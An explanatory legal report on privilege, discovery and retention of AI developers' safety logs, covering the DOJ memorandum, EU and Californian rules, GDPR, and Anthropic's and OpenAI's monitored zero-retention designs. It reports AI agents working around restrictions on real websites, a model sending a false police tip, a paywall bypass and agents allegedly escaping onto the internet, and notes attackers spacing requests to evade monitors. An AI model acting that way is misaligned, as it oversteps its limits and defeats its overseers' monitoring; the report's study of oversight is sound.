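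A narrower privilege would cover chats only when the chatbot openly acts as a lawyer or doctor. Peter Swire, a privacy law scholar, told Quartz in *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* that this would be worth exploring but differs greatly from treating every chat "like the most sensitive psychiatric conversation".

Arizona's *House Bill 2410* (2026) would have made a person's communication with an AI privileged wherever the same communication with a human professional would have been. The sponsor, a lawyer named Kolodin, told a committee that people need to admit "things that they might have done wrong" to get good advice, and the committee approved the bill 6–0, according to News From The States. The House passed it in February, but it died in June (BillTrack50, 2026). The bill dealt with what users tell an AI, and it would not obviously have covered what a developer's staff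 write about those users.

### Three records in the developer's files

For those records, developers have to rely on the same two protections that Heppner claimed.

Suppose a classifier flags the questions about the former employer's building, and a reviewer reads them and closes the case. No lawyer is involved, and nobody is preparing for a lawsuit. Neither protection applies to this *routine flag*, because the developer makes such records every day to run its service. Sending the file to the legal department after an attack would not protect it, since sharing a document with a lawyer does not, as Rakoff put it, "alchemically" make it privileged.

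After the attack, the company's lawyers order an *incident review*. They interview the reviewer, examine the classifier and write a report on the company's legal position. The developer has a good claim that this review is privileged. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege can cover what employees tell a company's lawyers to help them advise the company. The privilege covers the communication but not the underlying facts, so a victim's lawyer could not demand the interview notes but could ask the reviewer under oath what was in the conversation and why the case was closed.

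A review is not privileged merely because lawyers commissioned it. After a data breach at Capital One, a law firm engaged the security company Mandiant to investigate, but the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work. The bank then shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees and four regulators. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to produce the report, because the bank would have needed a similar one even without a lawsuit. Target ran two investigations of its own breach, an ordinary one and another to inform its lawyers, and in 2015 a court protected most of the second. An AI developer could also run two investigations, but it would have to give its opponents the ordinary one.

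The hardest record to classify is a safety team's message urging action. If an investigator writes to a manager that a user looks dangerous and the company should call the police, the message is an operational recommendation and probably isn't protected. Rakoff cited a 2025 ruling in the OpenAI copyright litigation for the rule that privilege does not cover a discussion of legal issues between two non-lawyers. If the investigator asks a company lawyer whether the law requires a report, the question and the answer are probably privileged.

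Many messages would both seek legal advice and help the company decide what to do about a user. Courts then generally ask whether legal advice was the main purpose, and may order the company to produce the rest with the legal advice blacked out. Copying a lawyer into a message is not enough to make it privileged. In the states' case accusing Meta of hiding social media's harms, a California judge called the company's in-house lawyer "absolutely wrong" about the standard for attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Atty 'Absolutely Wrong' On Client Privilege, Judge Warns*. OpenAI's investigators allegedly made a recommendation about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. It would be open to discovery if they made it to decide what to do about her, but perhaps not if they were asking for legal advice.

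A developer that wants to prove its lawyers' review was thorough will usually have to disclose the review, because courts do not let a party rely on a document while withholding it. Sharing the report outside the company can also waive these protections, so a developer that is open about its incidents may have less protection than one that keeps them secret. Giving a privileged analysis to an evaluator such as METR would put attorney-client privilege at risk, and most courts hold that a company that voluntarily gives such a document to a regulator cannot then withhold it from plaintiffs.

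### Self-critical analysis

Companies have long argued for a self-critical analysis privilege, which would cover honest internal reviews whether or not lawyers took part. It would apply when the public interest in such reviews outweighs the plaintiff's need for the evidence, according to USLegal's *Self-Critical-Analysis Privilege Law and Legal Definition*. The privilege began with *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal court in Washington refused to let a malpractice plaintiff see the minutes of meetings where doctors had reviewed a patient's death. The court thought that doctors would stop criticising one another if their words could be used in a lawsuit.

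Most courts have since refused to apply the privilege or have narrowed it. Lindsay and Solbakken (1999), in *Dispelling Suspicions as to the Existence of the Self-Evaluative Privilege*, wrote that it had led a "badgered existence" even in a circuit where some judges accepted it. Foley & Lardner's *Can the Self-Critical Analysis Privilege Protect Sensitive Company Product Evaluations?* reports that one federal district court in the Midwest presumed the privilege exists because most courts give it some recognition, but the appeals court above that court has not adopted the privilege.

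Judges doubt that companies would stop reviewing their own safety if they lacked the privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to protect a shipping company's routine safety reviews from an injured sailor. The court said companies already have good reasons to conduct such reviews, including avoiding lawsuits. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected the privilege in 2015, in a case about a child welfare agency's internal review after an infant died. In California, only the legislature can create privileges, and a state appeals court refused to recognise this one in 1996, so an AI developer sued there under state law has little chance of using it.

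Without the privilege, companies may still hold reviews but write less down. McOmber (2014) discusses a General Motors training slide listing words that engineers were allegedly told not to use in internal reports. A safety team with such a list could describe a user's plan for a shooting as "concerning content". That wording would embarrass the company less in court, but it might also fail to alarm the manager deciding whether to call the police.

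### Protected reporting in medicine and aviation

Lawmakers and agencies have written specific protections where they wanted more candour. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 created a privilege for "patient safety work product". This covers reports and analyses that a hospital prepares for a patient safety organisation, a government-listed body that collects and studies them. The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets pilots, controllers and others report unsafe events to NASA, which removes their names before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sees the reports.

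| | Patient safety work product | Aviation Safety Reporting System |
|---|---|---|
| What the rule protects | Reports, root-cause analyses and deliberations, from discovery and use as evidence in state and federal courts | The person reporting: the FAA may not use the report to penalise them, and waives some penalties for inadvertent violations reported within 10 days |
| Main exceptions | Evidence of a crime that a judge has reviewed privately and that is not reasonably available elsewhere | Accidents and crimes |
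| What litigants can still obtain | Medical records, bills, other original records and testimony about what happened | Radar data, maintenance records, the airline's files and testimony |

The evidence that these systems increased reporting is stronger for aviation. NASA received about 400 reports a month in 1976, when the scheme started, and more than 7,000 a month by the late 2010s. Reports grew far faster than air traffic, though some of the increase came from easier electronic filing. The FAA first tried to run the scheme itself, but handed it to NASA because people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

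The inspector general of the US health department found in 2019 that 59% of general acute-care hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and that nearly all of those found it valuable. These figures do not measure how many more errors staff reported because of the privilege. The federal law's effect is also hard to isolate because many states already protected hospital peer review. An earlier review by the same office found that hospitals' incident systems had missed about 86% of the harm to Medicare patients in October 2008, partly because staff did not recognise the events as reportable, a problem that a privilege does not solve.

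Aviation also achieved its growth without taking much away from injured passengers, because the scheme protects individual pilots from their regulator, not airlines from lawsuits. Courts have split on whether to protect airlines' internal safety reports. A federal court in Florida did so after a 1995 crash in Colombia, but one in Kentucky refused after a 2006 crash in Lexington.

### What would carry over to AI logs

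A law modelled on the medical privilege would leave original records open to discovery. Chats, classifier scores and flags would be equivalent to the patient's chart, while a later analysis of why a reviewer dismissed a flag would be privileged. The reviewer's own note is harder to classify because it was written while the danger was still developing. If it records a decision about how to respond to a live threat, it resembles a treatment decision in a patient's chart and should be open to discovery too. A developer would have an incentive to call it safety analysis instead.

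Plaintiffs suing an AI developer would lose more under such a law than malpractice plaintiffs do. A patient's expert can often show from the chart alone that a surgeon was careless. Plaintiffs suing a developer may have to prove what its staff knew and why they did nothing, and much of that evidence would be in the privileged deliberations. They may also lack the conversation logs, which are the equivalent of the chart. Hospitals generally have to keep medical records for years, whereas a developer may delete ordinary API logs after 30 days. A fair version of the law would protect the review only if the developer preserved the original records.

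The aviation model would deprive plaintiffs of less evidence, because it would protect the employee who reports a problem but still let plaintiffs obtain the company's records. Reports would be harder to keep anonymous than in aviation, however, because there are thousands of pilots but few frontier developers. A report that a model had broken into other companies' systems during a cybersecurity test would reveal its source to anyone who followed the news. The reporting body could hide the employee's name, but probably not the employer's.

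Existing law on AI incident reports does not make them privileged. Under California's 2025 statute on frontier models, the incident reports that developers send to the state are exempt from public-records requests, but a plaintiff can still demand the developer's copy in discovery.

A 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is a closer model. It keeps a company's report to the government, and any document created solely to prepare that report, out of evidence and discovery. Litigants can still seek everything else. If a similar rule had applied to the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the plaintiffs could still have sought the flag, the reviewers' notes and any recommendation to call the police, because nobody would have written those solely to report an incident to the government.

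## Laws that require records and laws that require deletion

Privilege protects few safety records, so a developer may prefer to keep fewer of them. That choice also carries legal risk, because several laws require companies to make, keep or report records, and American prosecutors now have instructions to ask why a company chose not to keep them. European privacy law, however, requires a company to justify keeping any conversation.

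### The Justice Department's memorandum

On 3 December 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche sent federal prosecutors a memorandum on how to judge the compliance programmes of companies that "develop, deploy, or use" AI (Department of Justice, 2026). The department calls AI "Super Intelligence" because an executive order in September told federal agencies to use that term. In *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI*, Robinson (2026) points out that the term's definition covers many ordinary business tools. The memorandum is therefore as relevant to a supermarket chain that lets an AI agent order its stock as it is to OpenAI.

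An American company can be criminally liable for what its employees do at work. Prosecutors consider the company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it and what penalty to seek, but a good programme is not a defence. Under the memorandum, prosecutors should also ask whether the company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved, and of what the AI system did.

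Blanche gives zero data retention as an example of a choice that prosecutors should examine. They should ask whether it was reasonable given the risks of the use, and whether the company kept other evidence. According to Robinson, they may also ask whether staff with some independence could reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems and outside suppliers.

A law firm that uses a model to summarise its own files could probably justify zero retention, since the summaries are saved in those files and an extra copy would put clients' secrets at risk. A company whose agent sends payments overnight would find this harder to justify, unless its own systems recorded each instruction and payment.

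Smalley (2026) reports in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* that the memorandum "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular method of keeping records. The department also says it does not want to be a "general regulator" of AI. Unexpected behaviour by a model is not in itself a crime, and deficient controls do not by themselves prove the intent that most offences require. A company with no logs has therefore not broken the law by ignoring the memorandum, but it may find it harder to persuade a prosecutor that one employee alone was responsible for some other offence.

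Destroying records is far riskier legally than never creating them. A federal obstruction statute, 18 U.S.C. § 1519, sets a sentence of up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, including one that has not yet begun. A company that chose zero retention for ordinary privacy reasons would lack that intent, but investigators would have reason to suspect it if the company made the switch the week after its agent defrauded a supplier.

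The memorandum also gives companies a reason to monitor. Prosecutors may credit a programme that failed to prevent misconduct, especially if the company detected the problem in time to fix and report it. Without records, a company would struggle to fix or report the problem.

Many companies that use AI agents could not currently produce a full account of what those agents did. Microsoft is testing a way to give agents such as Claude Code their own identities in Entra, its login service, so that a company can distinguish an agent's request from an employee's. But Robinson (2026), in *Microsoft spotlights agent identity preview in a week of government scrutiny*, notes that Entra's logs last seven days on the free tier and 30 days on paid ones unless the company stores them elsewhere. The logs cover sign-ins and administrative changes, not everything the agent did. New York's financial regulator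 is asking firms about agents that act for consumers, including how the firms keep evidence that the consumer authorised an action. Replies are due by 16 February 2027.

It is too early to know how prosecutors will apply the memorandum. The task force that helped issue it may revise it and has existed only since October, according to Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*. The hardest case will be a company that deleted its logs because it believed a privacy law required the deletion.

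### Specific duties to keep and report

Some laws go further than the memorandum and set a deadline or a minimum period.

| Law | What the company must do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 | Build high-risk systems that log events automatically, and keep the logs | At least 6 months |
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents to the state | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
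| New York's RAISE Act | Report safety incidents to the state | 72 hours |
| US child-abuse reporting law | Report known material, and preserve what the report contained | Report as soon as reasonably possible; preserve for 1 year |

The AI Act's logging rules apply to systems that the EU classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job or loan applicants. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because people can misuse it. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can spot risks and monitor how it works. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control. Article 26 requires the same of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

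Article 12 does not generally require a copy of every prompt and answer. But systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric features must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match, and who checked the result.

Suppose a German bank builds a system on OpenAI's API to rank loan applicants. The duty to keep logs for at least six months would fall mainly on the bank, because it created and uses the high-risk system. OpenAI's ordinary log lasts only 30 days, five months less than the minimum, but OpenAI could go on deleting its copy on that schedule.

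These articles don't apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but that year the EU agreed to postpone them in amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Under a different part of the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to document serious incidents and report them to the authorities since August 2025. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, commits signatories to keep incident documentation for at least five years. That is much longer than either company keeps ordinary API logs, so a developer that discovers an incident has to copy the relevant records out of the monitoring system before the system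 deletes them.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The term covers a catastrophe that a model causes. It also covers loss of control over a model, and theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), when either leads to death or injury. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law but has a shorter reporting deadline.

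SB 53 does not specify how long a developer must keep its users' conversations or its agents' transcripts. This weakens the law's 15-day deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, because the deadline starts only when the developer discovers an incident, and a developer with poor logs might never have to report anything. The law also requires large developers to publish how they will identify and respond to these incidents, which puts some pressure on them to look.

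Child-abuse reporting is a much more routine duty. In 2024, Congress lengthened the preservation period for reported material from 90 days to one year because investigators often couldn't get a warrant before the 90 days ran out. A knowing failure to report can cost the largest providers $850,000 the first time and $1 million after that.

OpenAI made 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it would have roughly 253,000 under preservation at any time. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same six months. Hash-matching produced 12,614 of them (84%), a classifier for new material produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, trafficking and similar dangers. Anthropic does not explain the remaining 254.

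Hash-matching can work on a file as it arrives, so most of Anthropic's reports probably did not depend on stored conversations. The law then requires the company to store what it reported, so for this kind of harm the log is a result of detection.

### Reconstructing what an agent did

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

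In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

The police had the text of the tip, and may have had the internet address that it came from. On that evidence, it was one more piece of junk. Anthropic's records could answer questions that the police could not:

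| Question | Police website's record | Developer's transcript |
|---|---|---|
| What did the tip allege? | Yes | Yes |
| Did a person or a model write it? | Probably not | Yes |
| What task had staff given the model? | No | Yes |
| Had the model met a restriction, and how did it get past it? | No | Yes, if the transcript includes every action |
| Did a monitor raise an alarm, and did anyone read it? | No | Only if Anthropic kept its alerts and access logs as well |

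A transcript is more reliable evidence of what a model did than of why it did it. The model's written reasoning may be incomplete, and an explanation it gives later would be even weaker evidence. Under the December memorandum, prosecutors want an account of instructions, decisions and warnings as well as actions, so a company also needs records of what its staff did.

If most of the two months passed before Anthropic noticed the tip, a strict 30-day retention limit would have deleted the transcripts that explained it before then. The police would still have had the spam, but nobody would have known that an AI model wrote it.

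SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to report the tip, because nobody died or was injured and the model did not deceive Anthropic to escape its controls. Anthropic disclosed it anyway, and within five weeks it appeared in a lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other organisations against five AI developers, lists the tip among many "loss of control" events. The plaintiffs also mention a model that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data, and allege that OpenAI took days to discover that its agents had escaped onto the internet in July.

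The footnotes for these allegations cite news coverage, so the plaintiffs did not need discovery to make them. They would need discovery to prove how the failures happened, and the transcripts would be an obvious request. Anthropic had good reasons to keep the transcripts and publish what it found in them, but it can no longer expect them to stay internal.

### European limits on keeping data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets a company keep personal data in identifiable form only as long as needed for the purpose it is used for, a principle called storage limitation. The law sets no fixed period for deleting a chat. Under data minimisation, the company may collect and use only the data it needs for that purpose. It must be able to show that it complies, and fines for the most serious breaches can reach 4% of its worldwide annual turnover.

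A developer can argue that it has a legitimate interest in detecting misuse, which sometimes requires stored text. The argument is strong for a conversation that software flagged yesterday, but weaker for one that a reviewer dismissed as fiction eighteen months ago. Anthropic's policies allow it to keep both for up to two years. Anthropic could say that it needs dismissed flags to train its classifier to recognize false alarms, but it would then have to explain why those examples must remain linked to a person.

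Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased, for instance when the company no longer needs it or they have withdrawn the consent it relied on. A company may still keep data that it needs to comply with a legal obligation, but only if the obligation arises under EU or member state law. It may also keep data that it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. The article has no general exception for safety monitoring, so a developer has to argue that the data is still necessary or that its reasons for keeping it override the user's objection.

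The AI Act's six-month minimum fits these rules fairly well because, as EU law, it can count as a legal obligation under the first exception. But Articles 19 and 26 set that minimum only where EU data protection law does not provide otherwise. The minimum also covers only the required logs, so a company cannot rely on it to keep every conversation.

The GDPR also gives users a way to obtain safety records, because Article 15 lets people demand a copy of their personal data. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. A reviewer's note that a user "seems to be planning violence" looks very similar to those comments. A developer might withhold parts of the note to protect other people or its trade secrets, but it could not refuse merely because the note was internal. A European user may therefore be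 able to read a note that an American would have to sue to obtain.

### The lawsuit over outside reviewers

A company can face liability for reading conversations even when it has a good reason to store them. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action accusing OpenAI of misleading them about their privacy. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

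The suit concerns a programme that OpenAI calls Project Lily. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI pays hundreds of contractors to read real chats and rate ChatGPT's replies. They don't see usernames, but they can see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which sometimes suggests where the person lives. OpenAI first runs the text through a model that removes personal details, but warns in its documentation that the model can miss unusual identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context.

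Project Lily is quality control, not a search for dangerous users. The GDPR restricts companies from using data collected for one purpose for an incompatible one, so a need to investigate threats would not justify showing the same text to people who rate ChatGPT's tone. Showing contractors what a user told ChatGPT last month may also conflict with the GDPR's data minimisation principle, because they can judge many replies without it.

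The plaintiffs' complaint is about what OpenAI told its users, which is also relevant to safety reviewers. Constantin reports that OpenAI did not answer when 404 Media asked where the company tells users that people may read their chats, and pointed to a help page only after publication. Anthropic also uses human reviewers to improve Claude, but says it does so only for users who opt in.

In September 2025, the EU's highest court held in *EDPS v SRB* that a company collecting people's data must tell them at that time who will receive it, even if the recipient could not work out who they are. A company that removes names from a chat before a contractor reads it would therefore still have to tell users about the contractor.

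A developer could keep reviewing conversations and reduce this risk by telling users plainly who may read them and why. But this notice could make it harder for users to keep their chats out of court, since Judge Rakoff relied on Anthropic's privacy policy when he held that Heppner's exchanges with Claude were not confidential.

### A deletion request that meets an American order

Suppose a ChatGPT user in Lyon writes a violent story in May 2025. A classifier flags it, and a reviewer decides it is fiction. On 10 June the user deletes the chat and asks OpenAI to erase every copy. The New York court's preservation order is in force, and LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* notes that it covers chats like this one.

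Without the order, the chat would normally be gone by 10 July. OpenAI might claim that the flag justified keeping it longer, but the reviewer's decision weakens that claim. With the order, OpenAI has several possible reasons to refuse:

| Reason to keep the chat | Does it defeat the request under the GDPR? |
|---|---|
| An American court ordered it | Not by itself, because the order is not EU or member-state law |
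| OpenAI needs it for a legal claim | Yes, but only as far as this chat is necessary |
| A classifier flagged it | Perhaps for a short time; less so after a reviewer dismissed the flag |
| An EU or French law required it | Yes, within the limits of that law |

OpenAI's best argument is therefore the exception for legal claims. It is a defendant in New York, where the court could punish it for deleting evidence, and the article does not limit the exception to claims in European courts. It would be harder to show that keeping any given chat is necessary. On the publishers' highest estimate, 0.006% of conversations, or about one in 17,000, were relevant to their case. A French user could fairly say that a story about a murder has nothing to do with newspaper copyright.

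In *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that American courts can order a party to produce evidence even if a foreign law forbids disclosure. The judge should still weigh the foreign country's interests, how important and specific the request is, and whether the information is available another way. OpenAI could use those factors to ask for an exception for European chats. Until it got one, it would have to obey the order or risk contempt.

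So OpenAI would keep the data despite the user's deletion request, mainly for practical reasons. A court could find OpenAI in contempt within weeks, while a European regulator would have to investigate before fining anyone, and OpenAI would have a respectable defence under the exception for legal claims. OpenAI also could not restore the data after deleting it.

In the meantime, OpenAI would still owe the user an answer within a month that explains why it has not erased the chat and mentions the right to complain to a regulator or go to court. It should also store the chat separately and use it only for the litigation. Keeping it available to product teams or adding it to training data would go beyond what the exception allows.

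On 26 September, the order's continuing obligation ends and the parties release European data from the hold. OpenAI then no longer has a reason to keep this chat for the litigation, so the June request should take effect without the user having to ask again. To keep the chat because of the flag, OpenAI would have to justify retaining a story that its own reviewer had cleared.

That result would be reversed if the user had threatened a former colleague by name and then attacked them. The chat would be central to the victim's claim, and OpenAI could keep it until the case ended, with or without a court order. Handing it to an American litigant would be a separate decision. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order does not justify a transfer by itself, but Article 49 allows transfers that are necessary for legal claims. European regulators advise companies to consider first whether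 anonymised data would be enough. It would not be enough here, because the victim's claim depends on who wrote the threat.

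## Zero data retention and logs held by the customer

In the Lyon example, OpenAI faced conflicting demands because it held a copy of the chat. Zero data retention (ZDR) avoids that conflict by leaving the provider with no text to delete or produce, but it also removes the data that software needs to find patterns across requests. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each designed a compromise in which the customer controls the text but the provider's software can still scan it.

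### What zero data retention covers

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a developer's promise to limit what it stores. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI tells eligible API customers that it does not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request, and that its staff cannot review them. Anthropic offers similar terms to customers it approves individually, for certain commercial products, including its main API and its programming agent, Claude Code, on Enterprise plans.

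The text still reaches the provider's servers, where the model reads it and classifiers score it. The software then discards the text, although several kinds of data can survive:

| What may remain | Why |
|---|---|
| Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | US law requires providers to report it, and OpenAI keeps flagged images for manual review |
| Prompts and outputs that Anthropic needs to comply with the law or "combat misuse or harm" | Anthropic's ZDR terms make an exception for them |
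| Classifier results | Anthropic uses them to enforce its usage policy |
| Application state, such as a file that software uploads today and asks about tomorrow | The feature cannot work unless somebody stores the file |
| Data sent to an outside website or tool | The outside company has its own retention rules |

The exception for misuse is broad and could cover the very conversations that a victim's lawyer would want, so a customer's most troubling exchanges may still be stored. Classifier results create a different problem, because a score may be kept without the text it rates. Under Anthropic's ordinary terms, a score can be kept for up to five years after the flagged text is deleted, but under ZDR the text may never have been stored.

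Companies sometimes confuse zero data retention (ZDR) with a promise not to train on customers' data. Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission, but it stores that data for 30 days by default, and a court can order it to produce whatever it has stored. Short retention also differs from ZDR, because a seven-day log always contains a week of conversations, and a preservation order can require the developer to keep them longer.

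Compliance with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, does not imply ZDR either. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that its HIPAA-ready service protects patients' information with encryption, access controls and audit logs, and does not require immediate deletion. A hospital could therefore meet its privacy obligations while its AI provider held weeks of patients' records.

### The dispute over Anthropic's rule

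With its 30-day retention rule of June 2026, Anthropic ended zero data retention for its covered models because it believed that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Many customers accepted the reasoning but still couldn't use the models. According to Anthropic, a company that lets another supplier store its sensitive data has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules. Rules also restrict who may read some of the data, such as privileged legal material and drug-safety reports.

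The day after Fable 5 launched, Microsoft told its employees not to use it for work, according to Mentat's *Zero, with an asterisk*. Microsoft resells Claude but is a major investor in OpenAI, so its reaction is a poor guide to what other customers did. Companies rarely announce declining a supplier's product. Better evidence comes from a professional services firm quoted by Anthropic, which said the later safeguards let it use AI in sensitive parts of its business where it previously could not.

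OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. In the announcement, OpenAI criticised "recent frontier-model deployments" that required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, without naming Anthropic. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* relays The Wall Street Journal's view that OpenAI was trying to win over Anthropic's unhappy customers. It also cites a Bloomberg report that the early testers included Microsoft and Databricks, a data software company.

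Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pushback from enterprises. OpenAI's offer probably did not prompt the design, since OpenAI previewed it only 13 days before Anthropic's announcement. *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (Help Net Security) reports that eight members of a group representing the security chiefs of large American banks had spent months working on EFS with Anthropic. Competition may have influenced the timing of the announcement and Anthropic's decision to offer temporary ZDR in the meantime.

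The word "drops" in Willing's headline overstates the change. Thirty-day retention is still the default for every covered model, and Anthropic limits the temporary ZDR to eligible organisations' internal applications. A bank could therefore use Fable under ZDR to check its own code, but its public chatbot would not obviously qualify.

EFS entered public beta on 23 November (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). It is open only to eligible organisations, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* states that applying does not guarantee access. Customers can use it through Anthropic's own platform and Amazon's and Google's clouds. Support for Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's AI model platform, is due later.

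The status of OpenAI's system is less clear. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but neither had been widely reported by early December.

### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Suppose that an engineer at an invented hospital group uses a Claude agent to look for a way into a supplier's network, taking one small step a day for two weeks. If the group had turned on all of the EFS options, the system would work roughly like this:

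1. Claude receives a request, and real-time classifiers check it on its own, as they would under ZDR.
2. Software moves the prompt and response into storage in the hospital group's own cloud account. Anthropic and its cloud partners keep no other copy after the transfer.
3. The group encrypts the log with its own keys, decides who may open it and records each access.
4. An automated monitor reads a rolling window of the log and looks for patterns such as offensive hacking, work on biological weapons or the use of stolen credentials.
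5. If the monitor finds one, it creates a "Safety Case", an alert that contains no prompts or responses. The group's security staff can collect it from their storage or through an API.
6. The staff read the flagged transcripts, decide what happened and report back to Anthropic.

*Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes most of these steps, and Abdullahi describes the report back to Anthropic. The same monitoring can catch an agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to enter a database its user never asked it to touch.

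Anthropic has not disclosed how long the rolling window is. Help Net Security points out that the length matters for working out what an attacker could hide by spacing out requests. Customers also store the data under their own retention policies, according to The Stack. If the hospital group deleted its log every seven days, a monitor built to compare 30 days of activity would have only seven days to read, unless Anthropic required a longer minimum.

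Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review, so a lawyer who learns that a company uses EFS would need to ask which options it turned on. A company that stored its own logs but did not choose fully automated review might still allow Anthropic's staff to read flagged text.

On Amazon Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs the monitor, and the data never leaves the provider's environment. A plaintiff investigating how the monitor had performed would then want information from Amazon or Google as well as Anthropic.

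Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the hospital group would pay its cloud provider for storing and reading the data. It would also need people to answer the alerts.

MindStudio, a software company, argues that EFS isn't zero data retention (ZDR) as most buyers understand the term, because Anthropic keeps a standing permission to read the data. It suggests calling it "zero data custody" instead. That is fair if "read" means scanning by software. For a customer moving from true ZDR, it may matter more that a full transcript now exists.

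### How Private Safety Processing works

If the engineer used an OpenAI model instead, the text would stay on infrastructure that the hospital group controls. OpenAI was also developing an option in which OpenAI, rather than the customer, would store the text, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. In both versions, automated systems compare related interactions for signs of misuse.

When they find something, the hospital group receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only its category and severity, and uses them to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff cannot open the text even after a flag. If the group thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can share the relevant conversations in an appeal.

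The announcement does not explain how software can scan text encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff do not have. Some automated process must be able to decrypt the text, at least briefly, and customers need to know what stops that process from copying it elsewhere. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia calls the design feasible but considers verification the hard part.

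Gogia also thought Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the vendor to hold the alert. That was accurate in August, but under EFS the customer can hold the case too. The clearest remaining difference is that OpenAI receives an alert directly, while Anthropic's announcement describes flags going to the customer.

| | Anthropic's 30-day default | EFS with every option on | Private Safety Processing |
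|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | Anthropic or a cloud provider | The customer, in its cloud account | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud provider, with customer keys as an option | The customer | The customer |
| Who receives the alert | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer | The customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity |
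| Who can read flagged text | A small set of approved reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

Anthropic keeps classifier results even under ordinary ZDR, so it may still have its own record that the monitor opened a case. A plaintiff would ask about that record.

### Whether the developer still controls the log

A log stored with someone else is still open to discovery if the developer has "possession, custody, or control" of it. Courts disagree about what control means. The federal appeals court that covers California held in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999) that control means a legal right to obtain the documents on demand. The appeals court that covers New York used a broader test in *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da Capo Al Fine* (2007), saying that a party may have to produce documents if it has "access and the practical ability to possess" them and the other side cannot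 get them.

Suppose the supplier discovers the break-in and sues both the hospital group and Anthropic. In California, whether Anthropic controls the log would probably depend on the contract. If the contract lets Anthropic's software scan the text but gives Anthropic no right to demand a copy, Anthropic probably does not control the log.

In New York, the supplier could argue that software able to read a log could easily copy it. Anthropic could answer that copying would breach its contract and that the hospital group could cut off access by withdrawing the key. Anthropic could also point out that the supplier can get the same transcripts from the hospital group, which is already a defendant, though that argument would be weaker if the hospital group had deleted them.

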